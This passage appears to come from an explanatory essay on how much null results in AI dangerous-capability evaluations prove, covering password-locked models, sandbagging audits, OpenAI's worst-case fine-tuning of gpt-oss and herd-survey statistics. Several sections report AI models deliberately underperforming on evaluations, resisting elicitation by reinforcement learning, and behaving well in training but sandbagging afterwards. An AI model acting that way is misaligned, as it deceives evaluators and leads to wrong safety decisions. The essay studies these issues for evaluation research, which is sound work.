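Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.9 and that the testers initially think the model is equally likely to have the capability or lack it. The evaluation misses a capable model 10 percent of the time and never flags an incapable one. After one null result, the chance that the capability is present is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9 percent. If the testers had initially thought the capability 90 percent likely, the same result would leave a 47 percent chance.

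An attempt here means a whole elicitation campaign. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial would need another expert, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. Counting every prompt as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

A good campaign provides as much evidence as a great many fixed prompts. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. When it fails, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. The success rate against acceptable models matters as much as the rate against unsafe ones. If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, even five such failures are weaker evidence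 than one failure of the campaign in Kaur's example.

Kaur writes that if the question is whether a model can produce an output under any elicitation procedure, a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is", because a capable model would be nearly as likely to produce nothing as an incapable one. That is true if detection is unlikely. By the formula, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.995 when the detection rate is one in 100,000 per prompt. But 5,000 clean prompts give 0.007 when the rate is one in 1,000, and a single clean campaign with a detection rate of 90 percent gives 0.1. A null result can therefore be good evidence of incapability, depending on the detection rate q, which testers can seldom determine from the test itself.

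To measure q, they need to run the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and see how often the procedure succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Benchmark auditors do something similar when they plant an effect and check whether they can find it. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that tests whether a model scores higher than it should on the public wording of a benchmark's questions. With 100 questions, the audit never detected a planted advantage of ten percentage points or less and detected a twenty-point advantage only 4 percent of the time, so an auditor who found no advantage would have learned almost nothing about whether one existed.

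A test may also need more than one detection rate. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a test's sensitivity as a function of how dangerous the capability is, because testers look for mild and severe dangers in different ways. For example, a procedure may reliably detect a model's ability to explain a known software flaw but rarely detect its ability to find a new one.

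### Surveys of cattle herds

Vets have used this kind of reasoning for decades. A country that wants to export cattle may have to show that its herds are free of an infection, and it cannot test every animal with a perfect test. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the statistical methods for such surveys, explain that a survey starts by assuming the infection is present at some low level, the design prevalence. If P is the design prevalence, Se is the test's sensitivity (its detection rate in an infected animal or herd) and n is the number sampled, the probability of finding at least one case is:

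1 − (1 − P × Se)<sup>n</sup>

*Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* (Calistri, De Clercq and colleagues, 2020) used these quantities to plan surveys for a viral disease of cattle in south-eastern Europe. For a design prevalence of 3.5 percent of herds, a blood test with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent confidence, a country needed to sample 106 randomly chosen herds, whether it had 20,000 herds or 100,000.

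The sensitivity figure came from trials on infected cattle, whose results varied. Experiments gave 83 percent, an early field study in Bulgaria gave 59 percent, and later ones in Serbia and North Macedonia gave 75 to 80 percent. If the Bulgarian figure were right, 106 clean herds would give only 89 percent confidence, and the survey would need 144. Lowering the design prevalence increases the required number of herds far more. To catch a new outbreak early, at 0.042 percent of herds, vets in Albania would have to examine 9,184 herds, ideally every five weeks from April to October.

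These surveys can only support the claim that an infection is below the design prevalence. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, from the European Food Safety Authority, adds that one positive test does not show that the prevalence is above that level. Likewise, one harmful output from AdvBench's 520 prompts would disprove the claim that the model never produces any, but not the claim that the rate is below 1 percent, because the upper bound would still be only about 0.91 percent.

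Vets also limit their conclusions to the places they sampled. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a survey for a disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, excluded unsampled municipalities and provinces from the calculation.

### Blind spots that every attempt shares

Some cattle infected with bovine viral diarrhoea before birth never test positive for antibodies. Meletis and colleagues describe these persistently infected animals as the main source of infection for others, because they shed huge amounts of virus but make no antibodies against it. A vet could repeat the antibody test on one of them a hundred times and get a negative result every time. A test with a sensitivity of 90 percent across a mixed group of infected cattle does not have a 90 percent chance of detecting the infection each time it is repeated on the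 same animal.

Capabilities can be hidden from every attempt in the same way. Suppose that a share c of capable models is beyond all the methods the testers try, perhaps because the capability only appears with a tool that nobody thought to provide. The testers detect the remaining capable models with probability q on each attempt. The probability that a capable model produces nothing but null results is then:

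P(null | capable) = c + (1 − c)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

More attempts shrink the second term but not the first. The table shows the chance that the capability is present after a series of null results, assuming even odds at the start and q = 0.9. The values of c are illustrative, not estimates.

| Failed attempts | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 12.7% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.6% | 17.2% |
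| 3 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

With c at 0.2, the chance never falls below c/(1 + c), or about 17 percent, however many times the testers repeat their methods, and it is already close to that after the second attempt. A different kind of method, such as fine-tuning after several prompting campaigns, can do more than further repetition because it may reach some models that the earlier methods could not.

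Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on an evaluation, could create a blind spot of this kind. A model that recognises a test and holds back may do the same in every test. Kaur notes that all the results would then depend on a single decision by the model, which limits how much they can show even when combined. A positive control that does not hold back would also lead evaluators to overestimate the detection rate for the model under test.

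This is a better defence of Kaur's remark about "any elicitation" than the one she offers. The set of all possible procedures includes many that nobody has invented, so c may be large. If c is close to 1, a null result would be almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability. If c is 0.2, null results can reduce the odds that the model has it to a fifth of what they were, but no further. Testers cannot tell from the null results how large c is, because a capable model in the blind spot produces the same record as an incapable one.

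Positive controls help less with c than with q. Testers usually create a control by hiding an ability that they know how to recover, so the controls tend to leave out those that nobody knows how to recover. A regulator who starts from even odds and wants the chance of a dangerous capability below 1 percent therefore needs a reason to believe that fewer than about one in 100 capable models would go undetected by every method the testers used.

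## Testing elicitation on models whose hidden ability is known

Researchers measure how often an elicitation method misses an ability by testing it on positive controls, which are models whose ability they already know. They build a control by training a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password, and they measure its ability by supplying the password. Then they try to elicit the same performance without the password. If they fall short, the method has missed an ability they know the model has.

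Researchers call these models password-locked and also use them to study sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on an evaluation. The term comes from sport, where competitors sometimes play badly on purpose to gain an advantage later.

A model could sandbag because its developer trained it to. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer trying to remove a dangerous ability might only hide it, and that future models might hold back strategically. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, sandbagging could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

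A password-locked model follows a fixed rule about when to perform badly, so it may differ from a model that works out for itself when to do so.

### One demonstration was often enough

In May 2024, Greenblatt and Roger, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and two colleagues introduced password-locked models, which imitate a much weaker model unless given a password. They created these models because few elicitation failures had come to light naturally. They then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations (worked answers to problems of the same kind) and compared the resulting scores with the scores the models got when given the password.

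| Task | Locked model (7 billion parameters) | Score after fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder | Close to the score with the password |
| Solving mathematics problems | DeepSeek Math | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining the mistake in faulty code | DeepSeek Coder | Well below the score with the password |
| Answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral | Close to the score with the password |

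On tasks that needed a long answer, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The model that explained mistakes in code probably fell short because it could not imitate the reference explanations well. When the team trained it on answers from the model it had originally learned from, it scored almost as well without the password as with it.

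The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the team used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If Claude 3 had abilities well beyond its predecessor's, those demonstrations might not have brought them out.

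Testers who cannot write good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the team fine-tuned it on 64 of the best, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so weak at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning did not work at all when a locked model produced only random text without the password.

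### Models that are harder to unlock

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods on more resistant models. Some had an ordinary password lock, and others were also trained with a method called circuit-breaking to make the lock harder to undo. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities in that study, but steering the model's internal activity failed. It also reports that only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and that Hofstätter's team recommended fine-tuning.

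Retests of the published models gave more mixed results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on four of these models, all versions of Mistral. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Method | Ordinary lock, base model | Ordinary lock, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
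|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the model | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

On the ordinary locks, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main comparison, whereas Greenblatt's team had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The demonstrations also came from MMLU, while Hofstätter's team had used questions about hazardous knowledge. Since fine-tuning is not automatically stronger than prompting, a tester who reports that a model failed "even after fine-tuning" has to say how many demonstrations were used and whether they came from the task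 being tested.

Le and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning. They locked eleven models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on grade-school science questions. They measured how much of the hidden performance each method restored:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password)

Fine-tuning recovered between 90 and 103 percent on the eleven models. A figure above 100 means the model did better after training than with the password.

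Le and colleagues then added circuit-breaking to one of the smallest models, after which fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent. With the password, the model still scored within four percentage points of the original, so the ability was intact. A tester without the password could have fine-tuned this model, seen little improvement and wrongly concluded that it could not answer the questions.

The scoring method can also make elicitation look more successful than it was. Le and colleagues tested their own technique, which sets part of a model's internal activity to the value it has when the model is performing honestly. On one of Hofstätter's circuit-broken models, it appeared to recover 89 percent of the hidden performance when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, as someone who wanted usable instructions would, much of the text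 was incoherent and the recovery fell to 35 percent.

### An auditing game with five models

The fullest study, published in December 2025, is by Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of researchers prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests. The final game, which followed a practice round with simpler models, included two password-locked models, Cedar and Oak, and three honest ones, Baobab, Maple and Yew.

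The red team made Cedar and Oak from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The table gives their scores as percentages.

| Model and test | Without the password | With the password | Original Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75 | 90 | 89 |
| Cedar, programming | 44 | 48 | 48 |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31 | 58 | 56 |
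| Cedar, graduate-level science | 37 | 45 | 49 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28 | 41 | 56 |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, examined the models' internal activity and tried many prompts. They classified only Oak correctly out of the five models. They were more than 90 percent confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

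Prompting contributed most to these mistakes. The blue team expected a better prompt to raise a sandbagging model's score more than an honest model's, but some honest models gained more than Cedar. Yew was in effect a copy of a much smaller Llama model, and its low scores reflected its real ability. The blue team had expected it to be more capable and was 95 percent confident that it was holding back.

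In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, they took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem that the model under investigation had difficulty solving. They trained the investigated model on this transcript many times, tested it at different stages and kept the best score.

On every test where they tried this, Cedar scored higher than it had with the password. The blue team became 96 percent confident that Cedar was sandbagging. They also lowered their suspicion of Maple to 49 percent, just under the 50 percent threshold for clearing a model. But they did the same for Oak, because they had run out of time to train it on a hacking exercise. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

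After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task therefore restored full performance in both underperforming models.

Oak gained only 13 points from the password, so by Le's formula its recovery was about 270 percent. The red team's training had damaged Oak's hacking ability, since even with the password it scored 15 points below the original Llama. The extra gain may have come from the demonstration repairing that damage or teaching Oak something new. In either case, Oak could score higher than it did with the password, so the "known" ability of a password-locked model is a minimum, like any other demonstrated ability.

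### Training on the task itself

The demonstration had to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one graduate-level science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Oak did not benefit in this way. A demonstration from the reasoning puzzles raised its score on those puzzles by seven points but did not improve its hacking score.

Greenblatt's team had found that when they locked a model on several subjects, demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even if each had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject they had not locked were much less effective. For Oak, only hacking was locked. A tester who suspects that a model is hiding a particular ability therefore cannot rely on training it on something safer to unlock that ability.

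The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. This had unlocked some models in earlier studies, including Hofstätter's, but it did not improve any of the five models' scores. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test.

### Recovering an ability and detecting concealment

A jump in a model's score after one demonstration does not prove that the model was sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team continued to believe that it was concealing its ability there. The small Llama model that the team used for comparison, and knew to be honest, gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. Keeping the best of several scores would also have made any model's gain look somewhat larger than it was.

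The largest misleading gains were on tic-tac-toe, where most of the models reached scores near 100 percent. The opponent always made the same moves in reply, so a model with no hidden skill at tic-tac-toe could win every time by repeating the game in the demonstration.

To detect sandbagging, an evaluator must distinguish a model that holds back from one that has never had the right prompt or example. Recovering an ability does not require that distinction. If training raises a model's score from 40 to 60 percent, a developer checking whether the model is below a capability threshold should use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look into training on the task as part of dangerous capability evaluations, although it did not reliably detect sandbagging.

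Detecting concealment still matters for other decisions. A developer who finds that a model has concealed one ability has reason to doubt its results on every other test, including those for which no demonstration exists. A 10-point gain from a model that concealed nothing would not cast doubt on its other results in this way.

A null result after training is more convincing than one after prompting, because training can teach a model an ability as well as elicit one it already has.

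### What a null result after training is worth

The blue team's prompts did not elicit Cedar's hidden ability, but a single demonstration did. A null result after prompting alone would have been weak evidence that Cedar lacked the ability, while a null result after training on the task would have been strong evidence. If the chance that the ability is present is 50 percent before testing, and training has a detection rate of 90 percent, a null result lowers that chance to 9 percent, as in the earlier example. If prompting has a detection rate of only 20 percent, a null result lowers it only to 44 percent.

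How often training detects a hidden ability is uncertain because the studies used so few models. Two recoveries out of two, as in the final game, are compatible at 95 percent confidence with a detection rate as low as 22 percent. Le's eleven recoveries out of eleven would raise that lower limit to 76 percent if the eleven models were independent samples of the models that testers are worried about. But one team locked all eleven in much the same way, and the same team's circuit-broken model resisted fine-tuning.

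Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that start sandbagging on their own. Greenblatt's team found some evidence that the origin of the behaviour matters. In one experiment, very small models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked. But researchers had put the lock in all of these models, and a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal might adapt to attempts to unlock it.

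The underperforming models in the final game were also too similar to support a general conclusion, since both came from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games, and say they cannot offer statistical guarantees.

Their tests all had clear right answers. A tester can write a correct demonstration for a programming problem, but writing one for an open-ended research project is much harder, and perhaps impossible if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on other tasks.

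*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* examines training when the supervisor is less capable than the model and cannot fully check its work. Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning reliably restored performance on mathematics, science and programming problems. With reinforcement learning alone, the models almost always earned the reward without doing better work. Demonstrations alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

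The combination has an important weakness, according to the summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. If a model can tell training from deployment, it can do well during training and sandbag again afterwards. The Decoder adds that the tasks were short and single-step, whereas long projects give a model many more chances to do subtly bad work.

Even when a few demonstrations recover everything a model is hiding, they do not show what it could do with better tools or scaffolding, or what it could learn from a much larger training run, such as the one OpenAI carried out on its gpt-oss models.

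## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, so that anyone could download and run them privately. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

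A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, ban users or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open release irreversible, because users can copy, modify and redistribute the model out of the developer's sight. So if testers wrongly conclude that an open model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer can't restrict or withdraw it when someone discovers the mistake.

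A claim that an open-weight model lacks a capability must also cover what the model could do after further training, since attackers can train it themselves. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that an attacker can train those refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should treat worst-case fine-tuning as necessary before an open release.

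### Playing the attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. It then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises with a command line and a browser. It released neither version.

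The threshold was "High" in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The study compared gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, to test whether gpt-oss was dangerous in itself. It also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to test whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything new.

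### Large gains from ending refusals, small gains elsewhere

The table shows the biology scores as percentages. The model scores are chart values from Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of the study. The last column gives the expert scores that OpenAI used for comparison.

| Test | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after | o3, without refusals | Best of the three open models | Experts |
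|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 20 |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

The zero in the first row came entirely from refusals. Training the model to comply raised the score to 62.5 percent, before it had any extra help with biology. A tester who mistook the refusals for ignorance would have concluded that the model couldn't answer questions on which it could outscore experts.

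All the extra training added less than three points on the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Wallace and colleagues made practice material specifically for that task, but the model stayed well behind the experts.

The sources differ slightly on the tacit knowledge results. Wallace and colleagues write that the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 first, as do the chart values. On separate tests from SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average. "Below o3" is therefore a fair summary of the troubleshooting tests, but not of every test.

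Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools. This made gpt-oss look stronger than it would have against models with the same training and tools, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little but does not affect whether gpt-oss was below High.

### Hacking exercises

The version fine-tuned for hacking was barely better than the original gpt-oss. On professional-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, it scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and three points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. OpenAI had no human scores for these networks but expected a security professional to solve all five.

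OpenAI reports 30 trials for each evaluation. As in the earlier example, zero successes in 30 independent trials rule out only success rates above 9.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who tried 12 times would have a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated what persistence would achieve on the professional exercises. They fitted a curve for the share of exercises solved within k attempts:

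share solved = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k<sup>α</sup></sup>

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means that each retry adds less. The fitted curve reaches 75 percent after 367 attempts. Attackers who search open-source code for flaws on their own machines might be able to make that many, but attackers trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not. The curve approaches 100 percent by construction, so it cannot show whether there are exercises the model could never solve.

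Removing refusals could not improve gpt-oss's results, because it had never refused these tests. The browser helped in only 4 percent of cases. Many failures were due to poor general competence. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues infer that more training on hacking was unlikely to help much, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general tool use.

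These are also the kinds of failure that a better scaffold can reduce, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Wallace and colleagues tried learning from successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four points. They concede that their scaffolds were simple and that systems that divide the work among several agents have done better elsewhere. OpenAI says the hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", but showing that the model is below a threshold requires an upper bound.

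### Outside reviewers

OpenAI showed an early draft of the method, with preliminary results from a different model, to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. METR (2025) explains that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three of the four biology tests then in use, so whether a model was classified as High could depend on this one. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all of them on a corrected version. It also added the practice material on faulty protocols and created TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online. At METR's request, it reported results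 for a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing, so that readers could distinguish refusal from inability.

OpenAI declined to apply a stronger scaffold to every test because it expected little gain. It also limited the reviewers to recommendations that were feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

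METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but cannot tell what scores would have stopped the release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues add that the release might contribute a little to biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

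### The argument as a safety case

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for AI safety cases with four types of argument. A developer can use an inability argument, or argue that controls would prevent a catastrophe, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. Later that year Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for inability arguments about hacking.

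OpenAI did not publish a safety case of this kind, but its conclusion depends on four claims:

- The tests stand for the danger.
- The testers were at least as capable as the attackers.
- The model did not hold back.
- Elicitation methods will not improve much.

The study mostly assumed that its tests were a good proxy for the danger. The High threshold depends on what a novice could do with the model's help, but no novices took part, and most of the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Some of these gaps are acceptable when arguing that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails at one necessary step cannot provide complete instructions for an attack. But a novice might get help with troubleshooting from somewhere else. Because the study used o3 as its standard of comparison, the result would also be affected by any mistake OpenAI made in classifying o3, which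 METR describes as close to the High threshold.

The study's evidence is strongest on the testers' skill, since few attackers could match OpenAI's researchers, training software and data. It is weakest on the budget it assumes attackers have. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the computing cost of the original training run for gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might be able to afford a similar run, so the assumption that attackers cannot train a model from scratch rests mainly on their lack of expertise and data. METR notes that OpenAI also left out better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the result.

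Wallace and colleagues did not test whether the model was deliberately underperforming, although training on similar tasks had undone such underperformance in most of the password-locked models. The specialised biology training raised scores by 0.3 to 4.6 points over those of the model with a browser and no refusals. Either gpt-oss was already near its limit or the training was not very effective, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Wallace and colleagues also report no positive control. OpenAI could have hidden a known skill at protocol troubleshooting in a copy of the model and checked whether the same procedure recovered it.

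To look for better methods, the study tested variations on existing ones. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve scores on the biology evaluations tested. This is evidence that an attacker in August 2025 would not have found an easy gain, but it is weak evidence about methods that nobody had yet invented.

### A tester in place of the attacker

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a test like OpenAI's can support an upper bound. The testers have to be at least as dangerous as the attackers they stand in for, as in the exception that Barnett and Thiergart allow for misuse by people. The essay gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled. Whether the bound holds then depends on how the two groups compare in labour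 and skill, which is much easier to judge than it is to list every possible prompt.

The testers need to find a method as good as any the attackers will find, not the best possible one. The comparison therefore holds only while the attackers' methods stay roughly the same. If a researcher publishes a much better way to train or scaffold models, attackers can use it on an old model, and the earlier testers no longer stand in for them. The essay concedes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

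It proposes that developers either forecast improvements and leave a margin for them, or repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests protects the public only while the developer still controls the weights. OpenAI could fine-tune gpt-oss again with the methods of 2027, but if the model then reached High, the company could not recall the weights it had released.

A claim that an open model lacks a capability therefore needs to state a date and an attacker's budget. The study supports the claim that an attacker with a few million dollars and the methods of August 2025 was unlikely to bring gpt-oss-120b to High. That claim extends to later years only if the gap between the model and the High threshold is larger than all the improvement still to come. After the extra training, gpt-oss was 26 points below the expert score on ProtocolQA but only 11 below it on TroubleshootingBench,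 and nobody outside OpenAI knows how either gap relates to the threshold.

A mistaken claim may do less harm as it ages. A training method invented in 2027 will probably work on newer open models too, and an attacker would have little reason to use it on gpt-oss if a stronger model were free to download. But a series of releases can become dangerous even if no single release adds much. Mowshowitz worries that developers will repeatedly release something slightly better than what already exists. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

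### What would overturn the estimate

To show that the study underestimated gpt-oss, someone would have to elicit more capability from the same weights on the same or equivalent tests. If the method was available in August 2025 and within the assumed budget, the original estimate was wrong. If the method is newer, the estimate may have been right at the time but no longer holds.

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who introduced password-locked models, was mostly satisfied with the biology evaluations but saw about a 25 percent chance that people would later judge the model to have been High. Greenblatt still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

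Some work from 2026 weakens the case that the study's small gains reflect a general limit on fine-tuning. Li, W and colleagues (2026) report in *Feyospace-v1* that an independent team of seven trained open-weight models to a leading level of hacking ability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) examines further training as a way to bring out harmful capabilities. Neither paper shows that OpenAI's estimate was wrong, because that would require retesting gpt-oss itself.

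Comparisons with newer models are even weaker evidence. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outscored every human expert on its tests of virology and molecular biology. That result shows how far models had advanced in eight months, but not whether better training would have brought gpt-oss to the same level.

OpenAI has continued to rely on the study. When it released gpt-oss-safeguard, models fine-tuned from gpt-oss, it reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because the new models had received no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This is consistent with the original claim, which was meant to cover any fine-tuning an attacker could afford. However, an attacker might try something that OpenAI did not. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training gpt-oss on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original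 training data could raise its abilities further.

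## Evidence of absence from theorems and from filtered training data

OpenAI estimated the limits of gpt-oss by training it as hard as a well-funded attacker might. Two other kinds of evidence depend less on how well anyone searches for the capability. A mathematical theorem can show that no model of a certain design can do a task, whatever its training. And if developers remove a subject from the training data, they have reason to expect, even before testing, that the model does not know it.

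### Two cups and a long list of swaps

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions, a step called attention. The number of layers does not grow with the length of the text, so a model that has to answer immediately has as many rounds of processing for ten thousand words as for ten.

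PARITY is the problem of deciding whether a list of 1s and 0s contains an even number of 1s. For example, if 1 means "swap the two cups" and 0 means "leave them", the cups end up in their original order only if the number of 1s is even. A person can solve PARITY easily by going through the list one entry at a time, but every entry matters, because changing any one of them reverses the answer.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with "hard" attention cannot solve PARITY for long lists. With hard attention, each attention unit looks only at the position that scores highest for it. The proof works as follows:

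1. Fix a small share of the list's entries at values that attract the attention of the first layer. Its units now look at those entries and ignore almost all the others.
2. Do the same for each later layer, fixing a few more entries each time.
3. The answer now depends on at most c of the entries that are still free, where c stays the same however long the list is.
4. In a long enough list, some free entry has no effect on the answer. Flip it. The correct answer changes but the model's does not, so the model is wrong about one of the two lists.

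This covers every hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and attention units, whatever its weights. Hahn proved the same for checking whether brackets match. The argument does not work for problems that a single entry can settle, such as checking that a list contains only 1s, because the transformer just has to look for a 0.

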